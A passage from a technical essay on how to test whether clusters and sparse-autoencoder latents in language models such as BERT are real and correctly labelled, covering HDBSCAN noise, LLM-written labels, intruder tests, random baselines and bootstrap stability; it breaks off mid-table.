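The results still depend on the settings. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* ran HDBSCAN 11,760 times on vectors for 12 topics, varying the minimum cluster size from 3 to 100 and the number of neighbours from 1 to 10. The number of clusters changed, but the median across topics never fell below 3.5. The runs therefore support the claim that there are more than two clusters, but not an exact number.

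### Noise in recent language models

In October 2026, Specht and colleagues applied HDBSCAN to nine model checkpoints (saved versions of models): GPT-2, two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, three sizes of Qwen3 and three training stages of Tulu-3. They took 100,000 tokens from each and clustered every layer separately. In the median case, 45% of tokens belonged to a cluster. The share fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in late ones, so in a typical late layer most tokens belong to no cluster, and HDBSCAN labels them noise.

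This does not mean that most late-layer representations are meaningless, because whether a token counts as noise depends on its neighbours and on the clustering settings, which were strict here. A cluster needed at least 50 tokens, so 30 closely related ice-hockey terms would all count as noise. The researchers acknowledge that their Wikipedia sample may contain too few examples of some specific concepts. They also kept only the smallest clusters, at the tips of the tree, instead of the most stable ones. If a cluster of numbers splits into percentages and sums of money, a number that fits neither group becomes noise, even though it belongs with the other numbers.

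The researchers also compressed each representation to 50 dimensions with UMAP before clustering. UMAP can change the distances between points considerably, so a token may become isolated during compression. Because they used the same settings in every layer, the decline in coverage across layers is more informative than the coverage in any one layer. The decline indicates that late-layer tokens form fewer dense groups of this size. Specht and colleagues attribute this to richer structure in the later layers, but smaller groups or more continuous variation would have the same effect.

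Noise points also do not mean that the data are faulty. *Clustering without clusters* warns that a noise point need not come from a noisy stretch of the recording. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) keeps the noise points for study, as ambiguous or unusual cases in which a language model's judgments are especially likely to differ from a person's. A high share of noise points in an uninterpretable BERT cluster would suggest that Ward's method had grouped words left over from other clusters, but it would not show that BERT represents those words badly.

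The clusters that remained in the 2026 study looked almost entirely interpretable to the language model that classified them:

| Model | Clusters | Semantic | Syntactic | Mixed | Left for "unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9,398 | 45.7% | 45.1% | 9.1% | about 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11,496 | 39.8% | 53.2% | 7.0% | about 0% |

The paper reports no figure for "unclear", so the last column is what remains after adding up the others. It is far below the 12.9% from the BERT annotators, but they had to say whether a cluster was meaningful, while the language model had to choose a type. "Syntactic" included punctuation, formatting, pieces of words and sentence position, so most groups of tokens could qualify. HDBSCAN had also already removed tokens that did not fit any cluster.

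Specht and colleagues treat the descriptive labels as hypotheses to be inspected. The labels are not used to form the clusters or to measure how similar two models are, so a wrong label cannot affect those results. Wrong labels can affect the percentages in the table, because these consist entirely of the language model's judgments. One label from a related model, "Function words and metals", shows why caution is needed, since it names two unrelated groups and no property that they share.

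### Several meanings in one cluster

Some uninterpretable clusters may consist of two coherent groups that the algorithm merged because K was too small. This could happen fairly often, since the annotators saw no meaningful larger group in 24% of the sibling pairs they judged. One could test this by undoing an uninterpretable cluster's last merger and showing each half to a judge separately.

When K is too large, the clustering may split a clear pattern into clusters of only two or three different words, too few for a judge to see the pattern. One can check for this by looking at the cluster's sibling.

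In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) tried values of K, the number of clusters, from 200 to 1,000 and found that the overall patterns hardly changed. This is reassuring about averages over many clusters, but it is little evidence that any particular cluster is stable, because one merger can completely change its contents.

Splitting a cluster does not always help, because its members may resemble one another only in a chain. "Penny" and "cents" are both about money, "cents" and "percent" share letters, and "percent" and "fraction" both express proportions. Each word is similar to the next, but no obvious property covers all four. An SAE could help because several latents can be active on the same token. If one latent is active on the first two words, another on the middle two, and a third on the last two, the cluster has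 three overlapping explanations instead of one.

### Averages of word fragments

When BERT splits a word into pieces, the average of the pieces' vectors can lie far from all of them. Suppose one word has pieces at (0, 6) and (8, 0), and another has pieces at (0, 0) and (8, 6). Both averages are (4, 3), so averaging gives the two words the same position, although every piece of one is at least 6 away from every piece of the other. A clustering algorithm would group these words together even if they have nothing in common.

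This problem could affect the BERT study because it used rare words, which BERT splits into pieces more often than common ones. A judge can easily spot a cluster whose words share a piece, but a cluster that comes from averaging different pieces is harder to recognise. Averaging is probably less of a problem in the last layer, because the model has had more layers in which to combine the pieces into a representation of the whole word.

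A researcher can compare the share of split words in the cluster with their share in the whole dataset, then repeat the clustering with only the last piece of each word. If the cluster disappears, averaging probably created it. Specht and colleagues avoided averaging by clustering the tokens themselves, so some of their clusters consist of word fragments, with labels such as "surname beginnings" and "consonant clusters".

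### A few dimensions that dominate distance

Ward's method adds up squared differences over all 768 dimensions, so one dimension with very large differences can outweigh the others. If two words differ by 20 in one dimension and by 0.5 in each of the other 767, their squared distance is 400 + 767 × 0.25, or about 592, and the first dimension contributes about two thirds of it.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such dimensions in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They measured the similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens by the angle between their vectors, then removed the dimension that contributed most to the similarity and measured again. In layer 11 of BERT, the similarities after removal explained only 4.6% of the variation in the original ones. In layer 12, the source of the annotated clusters, they explained 21.3%. One dimension out of 768 had therefore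 largely determined which tokens appeared similar. They found similar results with ordinary distance, which is closer to what Ward's method uses.

In all four models, the dominant dimensions responded especially strongly to full stops, to the first position in the input, or to both. They therefore probably distorted the clusters less in the BERT annotation study, which left out the most frequent tokens. Annotators recognised a pattern in 87% of the clusters, which also suggests that a single dimension did not determine most of them. It could still have determined some of the other 13%.

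Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which puts all dimensions on the same scale. For each dimension, the researcher subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

After standardisation, the models' word similarities agreed better with human ratings in almost every layer, except the early layers of BERT. To test a puzzling cluster, a researcher can standardise the representations, cluster them again and see whether the original members stay together.

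A cluster that fails this test may still reflect something the model uses. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the dominant dimensions barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, but newer models can behave differently. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layer of eight models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters and found between 4 and 38 dimensions per model with extreme values on most inputs. Setting these dimensions to zero in Qwen-14B reduced the share of next words it predicted correctly from 49.9% to 32.2%. Removing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points in any model. In most of the models, the extreme dimensions favoured frequent words such as "the" as the next word, though in two of the eight, removing them had little effect.

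A dimension's effect on the distances between tokens depends on how much its values vary, not on how large they are. If a dimension has the value 100 for every token, the differences between tokens along that dimension are zero, and it has no effect on the clusters. The number of extreme dimensions in a model is therefore not a measure of how unreliable its clusters are.

### Sentence position and word frequency

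A word cloud does not show where its words stood in their sentences. The annotators could have noticed a pattern of position by reading the sentences, but only if they thought to look for it. The 35 last-layer clusters that matched "first word in the sentence" had no counterpart in the embedding layer, which surprised Dalvi and colleagues because that layer receives each word's position directly. The list of categories covers only the first and last positions, so a cluster of words that tend to follow a comma, for example, would match none of them. Comparing the positions of a cluster's members with those of all the words in the data would reveal such a pattern.

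People also can't see that words share a similar frequency if the words come from many topics and word classes. A researcher can test for this by looking up how often each word in the cluster occurs in a large collection of text and comparing the frequencies with those of other clusters. Frequency is a less likely explanation for the 36 BERT clusters, because every word in that sample occurred between two and ten times. It varies far more in studies that keep all tokens, so it is more worth checking there.

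### Words that lead to the same prediction

A model that predicts the next word may group words by what is likely to follow them. "Circa", "since" and "January" differ in grammar and meaning, but a year can follow any of them. Someone who sees only the three words might find no pattern, but a list of the model's predictions would make it obvious. Similarly, some SAE latents that researchers first took for artefacts turned out to have a function.

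Specht and colleagues checked whether next-word predictions explained the clusters by giving the labelling model the ten most frequent predictions for each one. The model classified 93.4% of Llama's clusters and 96.3% of Qwen's as best explained by the input words and their context. It classified the rest as having explanations supported by both the input and the predictions, and these clusters became more common in later layers. It classified none as explained by the predictions alone. This suggests that purely predictive clusters are rare, but the instructions had described the predictions as auxiliary evidence, which may have made the model less likely to give that answer.

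The effect of a model's task is easier to see after fine-tuning. Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned three models to classify film reviews as positive or negative and then clustered their representations. They called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its words came from positive sentences, and defined negative clusters in the same way. The original models had only neutral clusters. After fine-tuning, positive and negative clusters appeared in the higher layers, while fewer than 5% of BERT's clusters in the final layers still matched a part of speech. A researcher who checked the clusters only against grammatical categories would have missed the new grouping by sentiment.

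They then put words from these clusters in front of other sentences. Words from the most effective negative clusters in BERT's last layer changed the prediction from positive to negative in 43.4% of cases. In a model trained to detect hate speech, words from toxic clusters changed up to 91.5% of predictions from non-toxic to toxic. The results table does not include words from neutral clusters, so some of the effect may come from putting any unexpected word at the start. The method also doesn't work for every task, since the researchers found no clusters tied to the answers when they trained the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

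### What the judge does not know

One of the annotators' labels is for characters from *Game of Thrones*. Someone who had never heard of the series would see only a list of strange names in that cluster. The annotators also had labels for Polynesian names and for places in Indochina, but they may have missed groups that people with different interests would have recognised. An automated judge may be able to identify more names than a person can, but it may also be given less of the cluster. In the 2026 study, the labelling model received at most 20 tokens and four sentence contexts, even though every cluster had at least 50 members.

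More judges and more context would help, but researchers would still not know how often judges overlook a real pattern. To measure this, they could mix in groups built around a known property, such as types of cheese or rowing terms, and count how many the judges call meaningless. If the BERT annotators missed even 5% of the coherent clusters, those misses alone would account for about 13 of the 36. Researchers could also add groups of randomly chosen words to measure how often judges find a pattern where there is none.

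## How a meaningless cluster acquires a convincing label

Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, had ChatGPT label 269 human-annotated clusters from BERT's last layer. The annotators had found no pattern in 26 of them. The researchers judged ChatGPT's labels correct for 21 of these 26 and presented this as a strength of the method.

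ChatGPT may have seen real patterns that the annotators missed, perhaps because it recognised more of the names and technical terms. Or it may produce a label for any list of words, even one with nothing in common. The prompt asked for a short label that best described a list of words, and it did not offer "no common property" as an answer. Evaluators saw each label beside the cluster's words and some sample sentences, and judged whether it was acceptable. Seeing a suggested label makes it easy to notice the words that fit and overlook the rest.

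Random word lists would help to separate these readings. Suppose ChatGPT had also labeled lists of words drawn at random from the same data, and the evaluators had accepted 70% of those labels. Then 21 or more acceptable labels out of 26 would occur by chance about one time in six, so the result would be weak evidence that the clusters reflect real patterns. If the evaluators had accepted only 20% of the labels for random lists, 21 out of 26 would be strong evidence. Another test is to use each label to predict which other words belong to the cluster. A label that ChatGPT invented for an arbitrary list should fail on words that ChatGPT was not shown.

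The number 26 also needs explaining, because the original study reported 36 meaningless clusters out of 279. Both counts leave 243 meaningful clusters. If these are the same 243, people had seen no pattern in any of the ten clusters that dropped out. If ChatGPT had failed on all ten, its success rate on meaningless clusters would have been 21 out of 36 (58%) instead of 21 out of 26 (81%).

Mousi and colleagues later released 39,000 labelled clusters from several models. If people would find the same share of these meaningless as in BERT's last layer, that is about 3,800 clusters, of which about 3,000 have a label that an evaluator would accept.

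### A preference for meaning

Evaluators found 244 of the 269 labels acceptable (90.7%). They judged 75.1% of the acceptable labels accurate and the rest imprecise, so about two thirds of all the labels were both acceptable and accurate. The three evaluators agreed fairly well on which labels were acceptable (kappa 0.71), but much less on which were accurate (kappa about 0.3).

The evaluators also compared ChatGPT's labels with the human ones. They preferred ChatGPT's label for 82 clusters and the human label for 58, found the two equally good for 121, and reached no majority on the other eight. In ten of those 58, a content filter had blocked ChatGPT's answer, for example on a cluster of words about crime and assault. In another eight of the 58, the words shared a grammatical form or a spelling, but ChatGPT's label was based on meaning instead.

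One of these eight clusters consisted of third-person singular verbs in the present tense, such as "walks". ChatGPT labelled it as actions or events in news articles. This label sounds more specific than it is, because all the sentences in the dataset came from news articles, so mentioning them fits every cluster equally well. The rest of the label, "actions or events", is roughly what verbs express, and it omits the grammatical form that sets this cluster apart.

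Across all the clusters, ChatGPT also gave more labels about meaning than people did, at 85.5% of the clusters (about 230) compared with 68.4% (about 184). It gave only 1.1% a label about spelling or another surface feature of the words, compared with 16.7% for people. The 26 clusters without a human label can explain at most 26 of the 46 additional labels about meaning. ChatGPT must therefore have given a label about meaning to at least 20 of the 59 clusters that people had described by their spelling, word form or grammar.

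Some of those 20 labels may be fair, since a cluster can have more than one true description. But the paper's abstract describes ChatGPT's labels as accurate and semantically richer than human ones, and part of that richness comes from reading meaning into clusters held together by something other than meaning. A prompt that also asked about grammar and spelling might reduce the problem. Adding example sentences did not always help. ChatGPT still gave an imprecise label to a cluster of cricket scores, such as 285 and 481, when it was shown sentences about the matches.

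### Finding the item that does not belong

An intruder test checks whether a group has a recognisable pattern without using a label. A judge sees several members of the group and one item from elsewhere, and has to pick out the outsider. If the members have nothing in common, the judge can only guess.

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues introduced the test in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) to evaluate topic models, which are algorithms that group words by how they occur together in documents. People saw six words in random order and picked the one that didn't belong. Five were the most probable words in a topic. The sixth was improbable in that topic but common in another, so that it wouldn't stand out just for being rare. In a list such as "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everybody picks "apple". A random guess is right one time in six. Models that were better at predicting new documents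 did not reliably have more coherent topics, and some had less coherent ones, so measuring statistical fit could not replace asking people.

Researchers now often use a language model as the judge. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied the test to an SAE trained on Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Each position in a protein's chain of amino acids is called a residue, and residues play the role that tokens play in a language model. They showed the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four stretches of protein on which a latent was active and one on which it was not. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judge was right at least 50% of the time for 17 of the 141 latents, with an average of 40 trials per latent.

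The judge's accuracy depended heavily on how many tokens it was allowed for its answer. On 20 control cases where the shared pattern was a known amino acid, it was right in 17% of trials with 16 tokens and 97% with 512. Changing the wording of the prompt made much less difference. Without these controls, the researchers might have concluded that almost none of the latents had a pattern, when the judge had too few tokens to work out its answer.

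Jedryszek and Crook also checked what the judge was responding to. A simple rule that looked only at which amino acids were highlighted picked the intruder in 36.3% of all trials, slightly more often than Claude (34.3%). Of the 17 latents that passed with Claude as the judge, 16 also passed with the rule. Most of the passes therefore showed that a latent responded to one kind of amino acid, which is a real pattern but little evidence that the judge recognised anything about the protein's structure or function. They recommend choosing intruders with the same amino acid, so that the judge has to find some other difference.

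The same advice applies to clusters of words. In a cluster containing "baked", "grilled", "simmered" and "roasted", a judge can spot the intruder "Denmark" by noticing that the other words are verbs, but to spot "painted" the judge has to notice that they are about cooking. Only spotting "painted" supports the label "cooking", although a judge who had spotted "Denmark" might well have suggested that label too. Good sources of difficult intruders are the cluster's sibling in the merger tree and words that match the members in word class, capitalisation and frequency.

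Even a cluster whose members have no common property can pass a test in which a judge picks the odd word out. Specht and colleagues' language model labelled one cluster "Function words and metals". If half of such a cluster's members were function words and half were metals, a judge shown four random members and the name of a fruit would pick whichever word was the only one of its kind, and would guess if there were two such words.

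| The four members | How often | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All of one kind | 1/8 | 100% |
| Two of each kind | 3/8 | 100% |
| Three of one kind, one of the other | 1/2 | 50% |

Overall accuracy is 75%, far above the 20% expected from guessing, even though nothing connects the function words with the metals. A high score in an intruder test therefore shows that a cluster has some structure, but not whether one label can describe it.

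### Using the label to sort new examples

A cluster's label should fit items that the labeller has not seen, and this can be tested by using the labels to sort new items. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test in an appendix. The researchers had divided web texts into 64 clusters to find subjects missing from their speech recordings. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet texts from the centre of each cluster, with texts from neighbouring clusters for contrast, and it wrote a title, a description, and rules for what to include and exclude. They then gave the model the full list of labels and asked it to assign each held-out text to one cluster. It chose the right cluster for 56% of the texts, compared with 1.6% by chance.

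This is strong evidence that the labels carry information about the clusters, but they are still far from exact. If every label narrowed the choice to two clusters and the model then guessed, it would be right 50% of the time, so 56% is close to what one would expect from labels that identify the general area but often don't rule out a similar cluster. An average can also conceal labels that don't work at all, so the accuracy on texts from a particular cluster is more useful for deciding whether that cluster's label is false.

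Two features of this test affect how well its results apply to BERT's clusters. The 64 clusters group the outputs of a separate model designed to place texts with similar content close together, so subject labels are more likely to work for them than for a language model's internal representations. A single model also wrote the labels and sorted the texts, so it may have understood its own labels in ways another reader would not. Having a different model or a person sort the texts would remove this advantage.

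The usual test for SAE latents uses two language models. One reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a description, and the other uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on other texts. The closer these predictions are to the latent's real activations, the higher its score. Jedryszek and Crook object that the score depends on both whether the latent has a pattern and how well the first model described it, so a low score could mean that the latent is meaningless or that its description is bad.

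They therefore tested descriptions separately, after the intruder test. They divided each description into a claim about the amino acid and a claim about its context. For example, a latent might respond to histidine (an amino acid) where it helps to bind zinc. To test the context, they calculated how much more common the annotated feature was among the latent's residues than among all residues of the same kind:

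enrichment = (share of the latent's histidines that bind zinc) / (share of all histidines that bind zinc)

A latent that responded to all histidines alike would have an enrichment of 1, so the context claim could not pass on the amino acid alone. Among the 17 latents that had passed the intruder test, every claim about the amino acid held up, but only 11 of the 16 testable context claims did. The other five descriptions had added unsupported detail to a correct observation, as ChatGPT had done with the verbs "in news articles". Such false labels are hard to notice because they are partly true.

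One latent in the results failed the intruder test with a score of only 42%, but its description as a zinc latent agreed with the annotations. A cluster that fails one test of interpretability may still have a pattern that a more specific test can confirm.

Another way to judge labels and pictures of clusters is to test whether they help people anticipate what a model will do. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, people tried to identify a model's prediction from a visualisation of the concept behind it. They succeeded in 78% of cases with the paper's method and in 54% with ordinary clustering. Two of the paper's three tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. If the 54% comes from such a task, the ordinary clusters barely helped people identify the prediction, however coherent they may have looked.

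### Cases that fit the label but are missing

Most tests of a label check whether the members of a cluster fit it. They can miss things that fit the label but are not in the cluster. For example, a latent might be active only on texts about watermelons, but on only half of those texts. A researcher who reads only the texts that activate it may think "watermelons" is a perfect label, because they would never see the other half.

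Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how often this happens in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated the latent, asked for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. They didn't give the language model a description of the latent because, in early trials, descriptions were often too general and made the new texts less likely to activate it. Their main analysis covered 2,061 latents from an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B.

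Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.24, so the interpretability score is a weak predictor of how many cases a latent misses.

To check whether the new texts resembled the old ones closely enough, people compared new texts that had failed to activate a latent with texts that did activate it, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The latents, rather than the new texts, therefore seem to explain most of the failures. The true share of unreliable latents could be higher than 6%, because the researchers had excluded about 79% of the latents they sampled,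 either for being too rarely active or for no longer responding when their example texts were shortened.

One known cause is feature absorption. An SAE learns to keep as few latents active as possible, so a latent for mathematics may stay inactive on a text about algebra if a more specific algebra latent is already active. The label "mathematics" then needs an exception for such texts, but a reader couldn't tell that from the latent's examples. Tian and colleagues found that larger SAEs miss more cases on average. Clusters have a similar problem because each word occurrence can belong to only one of them. A cluster labelled "ice hockey" may contain only ice-hockey terms, while many other ice-hockey terms are in clusters of teams, injuries or surnames.

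Missed cases matter more for some uses of a label than for others. The protein latent that responds to a particular three-amino-acid motif detected only 9 of the 23 copies in the data, but where it did respond, the motif was 114 times as common as among all histidines. This makes the motif an excellent clue to what the latent has picked up, even though the latent would miss most cases if used as a detector. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, argue that safety work needs the stricter standard of reliable detection. They count a latent as interpretable only if it responds reliably to a human concept and changing it alters that concept in the output. Using open SAEs for Llama 3.1, they reproduced basic results from Anthropic's research, but they also found latents that behaved unexpectedly and had difficulty distinguishing latents with similar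 themes.

### Comparing machine labels with human labels and distractors

A more demanding way to evaluate a label is to have some people describe the same evidence, then have others rate the label alongside those descriptions and some wrong ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which Guide Labs published in August 2026, did this for its concept library, Atlas. The developers discarded the least coherent clusters before labelling, then tested whether a language model's labels for the rest named anything people would recognise.

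People did not see the clusters themselves. For each concept, they saw words that were unusually common in texts about it, which the researchers ranked by their lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

Here P(w | c) is the frequency of the word w in texts with concept c, and P(w) is its frequency in all texts. If "sourdough" makes up 0.5% of the words in texts about baking and 0.001% of all words, its lift is 500. A common word such as "the" has a lift of about 1 and does not appear in the list.

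In the first phase, nine people wrote names for the word lists of 100 concepts and rated how recognisable each concept was, from 1 to 5. Of the 303 ratings, 55% were 4 or 5 (recognisable), 27% were 3 (borderline) and 17% were 1 or 2 (incoherent or noisy). Unlike the evaluators of ChatGPT's labels, these people could reject a list before anyone had suggested a name for it.

In the second phase, eight people rated, again from 1 to 5, how well different labels fitted the word lists of 34 of these concepts. They did not know where the labels came from, and nobody rated a label they had written. Each list came with the machine label, usually two human labels, and two distractors, which were real labels of other concepts. One distractor came from a concept whose label had a similar vector, and the other from a nearby concept in a library classification. For a few lists, a deliberately generic filler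 replaced a missing human label.

| Name | Average score | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Machine label | 3.98 | 205 |
| Human label | 3.50 | 402 |
| Distractor with a similar vector | 2.72 | 205 |
| Distractor from the classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

The machine labels scored well above the distractors, so the raters were not just approving any plausible label. They also scored higher than the human labels, and when the researchers compared ratings in pairs, the machine label beat the human one with a probability of 0.62. This may be partly because the language model saw 50 to 100 text tags from the cluster, while people had only the list of words. Some concepts also required expert knowledge that the human labellers may have lacked.

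The first distractor is the label of a different concept, yet its score of 2.72 is closer to the human labels' scores than to the generic filler's. A rater who saw it alone might well accept it. Studies in which raters judge only whether a label is acceptable may therefore count wrong labels as correct.

The study also offers some evidence on whether the language model's labels describe real structure. They fitted better when people had found the word list more coherent, with a correlation of 0.46, and the correlation for human labels was similar. The model's labels scored 0.22 points higher than human labels for the least coherent concepts and more than 0.5 points higher for the others. Guide Labs takes these results as a sign that the model names real structure, since the fit of invented names should not depend so much on the evidence. That is reasonable on average, but the model named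 every concept, including those whose word lists people called incoherent, and readers can't tell from the names alone which concepts those are.

These results concern clusters of short text tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", that were written by a language model. Every item in an Atlas cluster is therefore already a description in words, while the items in a cluster of BERT's representations are not necessarily so. The researchers say that their study validates the labelling procedure but does not certify each concept. The study is good evidence that language models can name groups of related phrases, but naming an unexplained group of internal representations is harder and carries a greater risk of inventing something.

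### Controls with nothing learned

Finding convincing labels in a trained network is not enough to show what it has learned if the same method also finds them in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They replaced the trained parameters of Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting representations. They then used a standard pipeline to describe the latents and score the descriptions. In many settings, latents from the random models scored similarly to those from the trained models.

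The descriptions could still be true. A random network turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can learn a latent that is active only on the word "river". The label "the word 'river'" is then correct and would pass an intruder test and a sorting test, but the pattern comes entirely from the text. Similarly, latents in the protein study passed the intruder test mainly because they responded to one amino acid.

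An earlier experiment supports this explanation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights. Many of its latents responded to single tokens. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material such as computer code, and the researchers found no sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives a model richer structure than the text alone would. If random models score well on average because their simple latents are easy to describe, the two studies are compatible. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend using random models as a routine baseline and measuring how abstract the latents are, so that a latent for one word counts less than a latent for an idea that many different words express.

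Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made the SAE partly random instead. They built three baselines that restricted either the SAE's directions or its activation patterns to random values. The results were close to those of fully trained SAEs:

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
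| Recognising known concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing specific outputs of the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In a test on artificial data with known correct directions, SAEs reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the directions. An SAE can therefore rebuild representations fairly well from mostly wrong directions.

An interpretability score of 0.90 is not good evidence for an SAE's particular directions, because largely random directions can reach 0.87. Many SAE latents may still correspond to something in the model, since the baselines are only partly random. When the directions are fixed, training can still adjust when each latent becomes active, and among thousands of random directions, some will lie near useful ones. The baselines also work on a trained model's representations, which contain real structure. The artificial data may differ from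 a language model's representations in ways that make recovery harder.

A researcher could apply the same control to BERT's clusters without training an SAE. They would give BERT random parameters, cluster the same 210,000 word occurrences with Ward's method, and have the same judge label the results without knowing which model they came from. Many of the random model's clusters would probably consist of repeated occurrences of the same few words, or of words that share a fragment, and labels saying so would be accurate. But if the judge also found subjects such as "international politics" in them about as often as in the trained model's clusters, those labels would reflect how the judge interprets clusters rather than what BERT learned.

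### A pattern that changes with the dataset

A label can pass every test on one collection of text and fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, using several text collections, including Wikipedia and books. A neuron's top sentences within one collection often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another could have an equally obvious, unrelated theme. They found the same effect for combinations of neurons.

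A small invented example in two dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose that a neuron's activation is a sentence's horizontal position:

| Collection | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| News | Football | (9, 0) |
| News | Elections | (2, 0) |
| Encyclopedia | Chemistry | (9, 20) |
| Encyclopedia | Rivers | (1, 20) |

The neuron responds most strongly to football in the news and to chemistry in the encyclopedia, so a researcher who reads only news would call it a football neuron. Each set of top sentences is coherent because its members are close together in both dimensions, but the neuron responds to only one of them, and neither label describes that dimension. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to this kind of geometry and to each collection covering only a narrow part of the language. They recommend testing every label on more than one dataset.

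Clusters should be somewhat less prone to the illusion than neurons, because the members of a compact cluster are close together in most dimensions, while a neuron constrains only one. But BERT's annotated clusters come entirely from 2018 news sentences, and words from other kinds of text may fall in the same region. A cluster that looks like football terms in the news could also include terms for chess, board games or warfare in novels, in which case "contests" might be a better label.

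To test this, a researcher could assign words from novels or encyclopedia articles to the cluster, using a classifier like the one Dalvi and colleagues trained, and ask a judge who has not seen the original label to describe those words. If the description doesn't match the label, the classifier may have assigned the words wrongly, so the researcher would want to check that the new words lie as close to the cluster as its original members do before giving up the label.

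## Testing whether an unnamed cluster is stable

A researcher can test whether a cluster is a real grouping in the model's representations before knowing what it means, by repeating the clustering on a slightly different sample of the data. A real cluster should reappear nearly unchanged, while one that depends on which sentences were sampled should break up or merge with neighbouring clusters.

### Resampling the data and clustering again

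Hennig (2007), in *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability*, developed a test of this kind for single clusters. An average over a whole clustering can hide large differences, because some clusters may be very stable while others in the same clustering are extremely unstable. The test uses the bootstrap, which makes a new dataset of the same size by drawing points at random from the original and putting each one back before the next draw. Some points come up several times, and about 37% never do. The procedure has four steps:

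1. Draw a bootstrap sample.
2. Cluster it with the same algorithm and settings.
3. For each original cluster, find the new cluster that overlaps with it most, and record the overlap.
4. Repeat, usually 100 times, and average the overlaps for each original cluster.

The measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, which is another name for the IoU used earlier to score logical formulas:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

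Here A consists of the original cluster's members that came up in the sample, and B is the new cluster. Suppose that a cluster has 12 words and that five runs give these invented results:

| Run | Original members in the sample | Size of the best match | Shared members | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
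| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| 5 | 6 | 15 | 6 | 6/15 = 0.40 |

The cluster split in half in run 4 and merged with a neighbour in run 5, and its average is 0.70. The software manual for the test, R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, gives these guidelines for the average:

| Average similarity | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | Highly stable |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | Stable |
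| 0.60 to 0.75 | There may be a pattern, but it is doubtful which points belong to it |
| Below 0.60 | The cluster should not be trusted |

A cluster counts as dissolved in a run if its similarity is 0.5 or less. Above 0.5, the two clusters each contain more than half of the other's members, so no other cluster could match as well. The example cluster dissolved in two of five runs, and its average similarity is in the doubtful range.

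A researcher testing BERT's clusters would have to choose whether to resample single occurrences or whole words. The data contain several occurrences of most words, and these often lie close together. If the researcher draws single occurrences, a cluster can look stable because other occurrences of the same words replace the missing ones. Drawing whole words, with all their occurrences, is a stricter test of whether the grouping extends beyond a few words. The test also takes a lot of memory with Ward's method. A bootstrap sample of 200,000 representations contains about 126,000 different ones, so each of the 100 runs would need roughly 160 gigabytes.

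A cluster can have a high average similarity without being separate from its neighbours. Suppose points lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and the algorithm has to form two clusters. It will cut the line near the middle every time. If the cut moves from 0.50 to 0.52, the left cluster still has a similarity of 0.50/0.52, or 0.96, even though the line has no gap. The R Documentation warns that inflexible clustering methods can produce clusters that are stable but not valid.

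### Comparing with data that have no clusters

A researcher can run a clustering algorithm on null data, which are artificial points without clusters, to measure how much structure it reports even when there are no clusters to find. Unlike null data, the random-model controls in the previous section still use real text.

The best-known comparison of this kind is the gap statistic, which the statisticians Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie proposed in 2001. Like the elbow method, it uses the total spread within clusters, W, but it measures how much lower W is in the real data than in null data with the same K:

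Gap(K) = (average of log W over many null datasets) − log W in the real data

On an evenly filled line, cutting the data into K equal pieces divides the spread by K². If the real data consist of two compact groups, the first cut reduces the spread much more than that, but later cuts do not:

| K | W, null data | W, real data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
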